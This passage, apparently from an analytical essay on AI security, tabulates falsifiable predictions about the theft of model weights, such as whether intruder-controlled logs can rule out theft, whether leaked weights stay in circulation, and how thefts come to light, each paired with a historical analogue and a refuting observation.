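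| If a developer's only logs were on machines an intruder controlled, investigators won't be able to rule out a theft of weights | DigiNotar | Investigators rule one out from those logs alone |
| If a thief publishes a leading model's weights, working copies will still be in circulation a year later | LLaMA | Nobody can find a working copy after a year |
| The first ten known thefts of weights will come to light through developers, governments, tip-offs or the thieves themselves | Symantec and Fina, where the logs worked because browsers required them | An outsider discovers one of them from a public log |

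The prediction about ceremony mistakes is the weakest, because companies report mistakes more readily than thefts and may not notice a theft. The prediction about offline archives has a similar weakness, though a broken seal would be easy to see.
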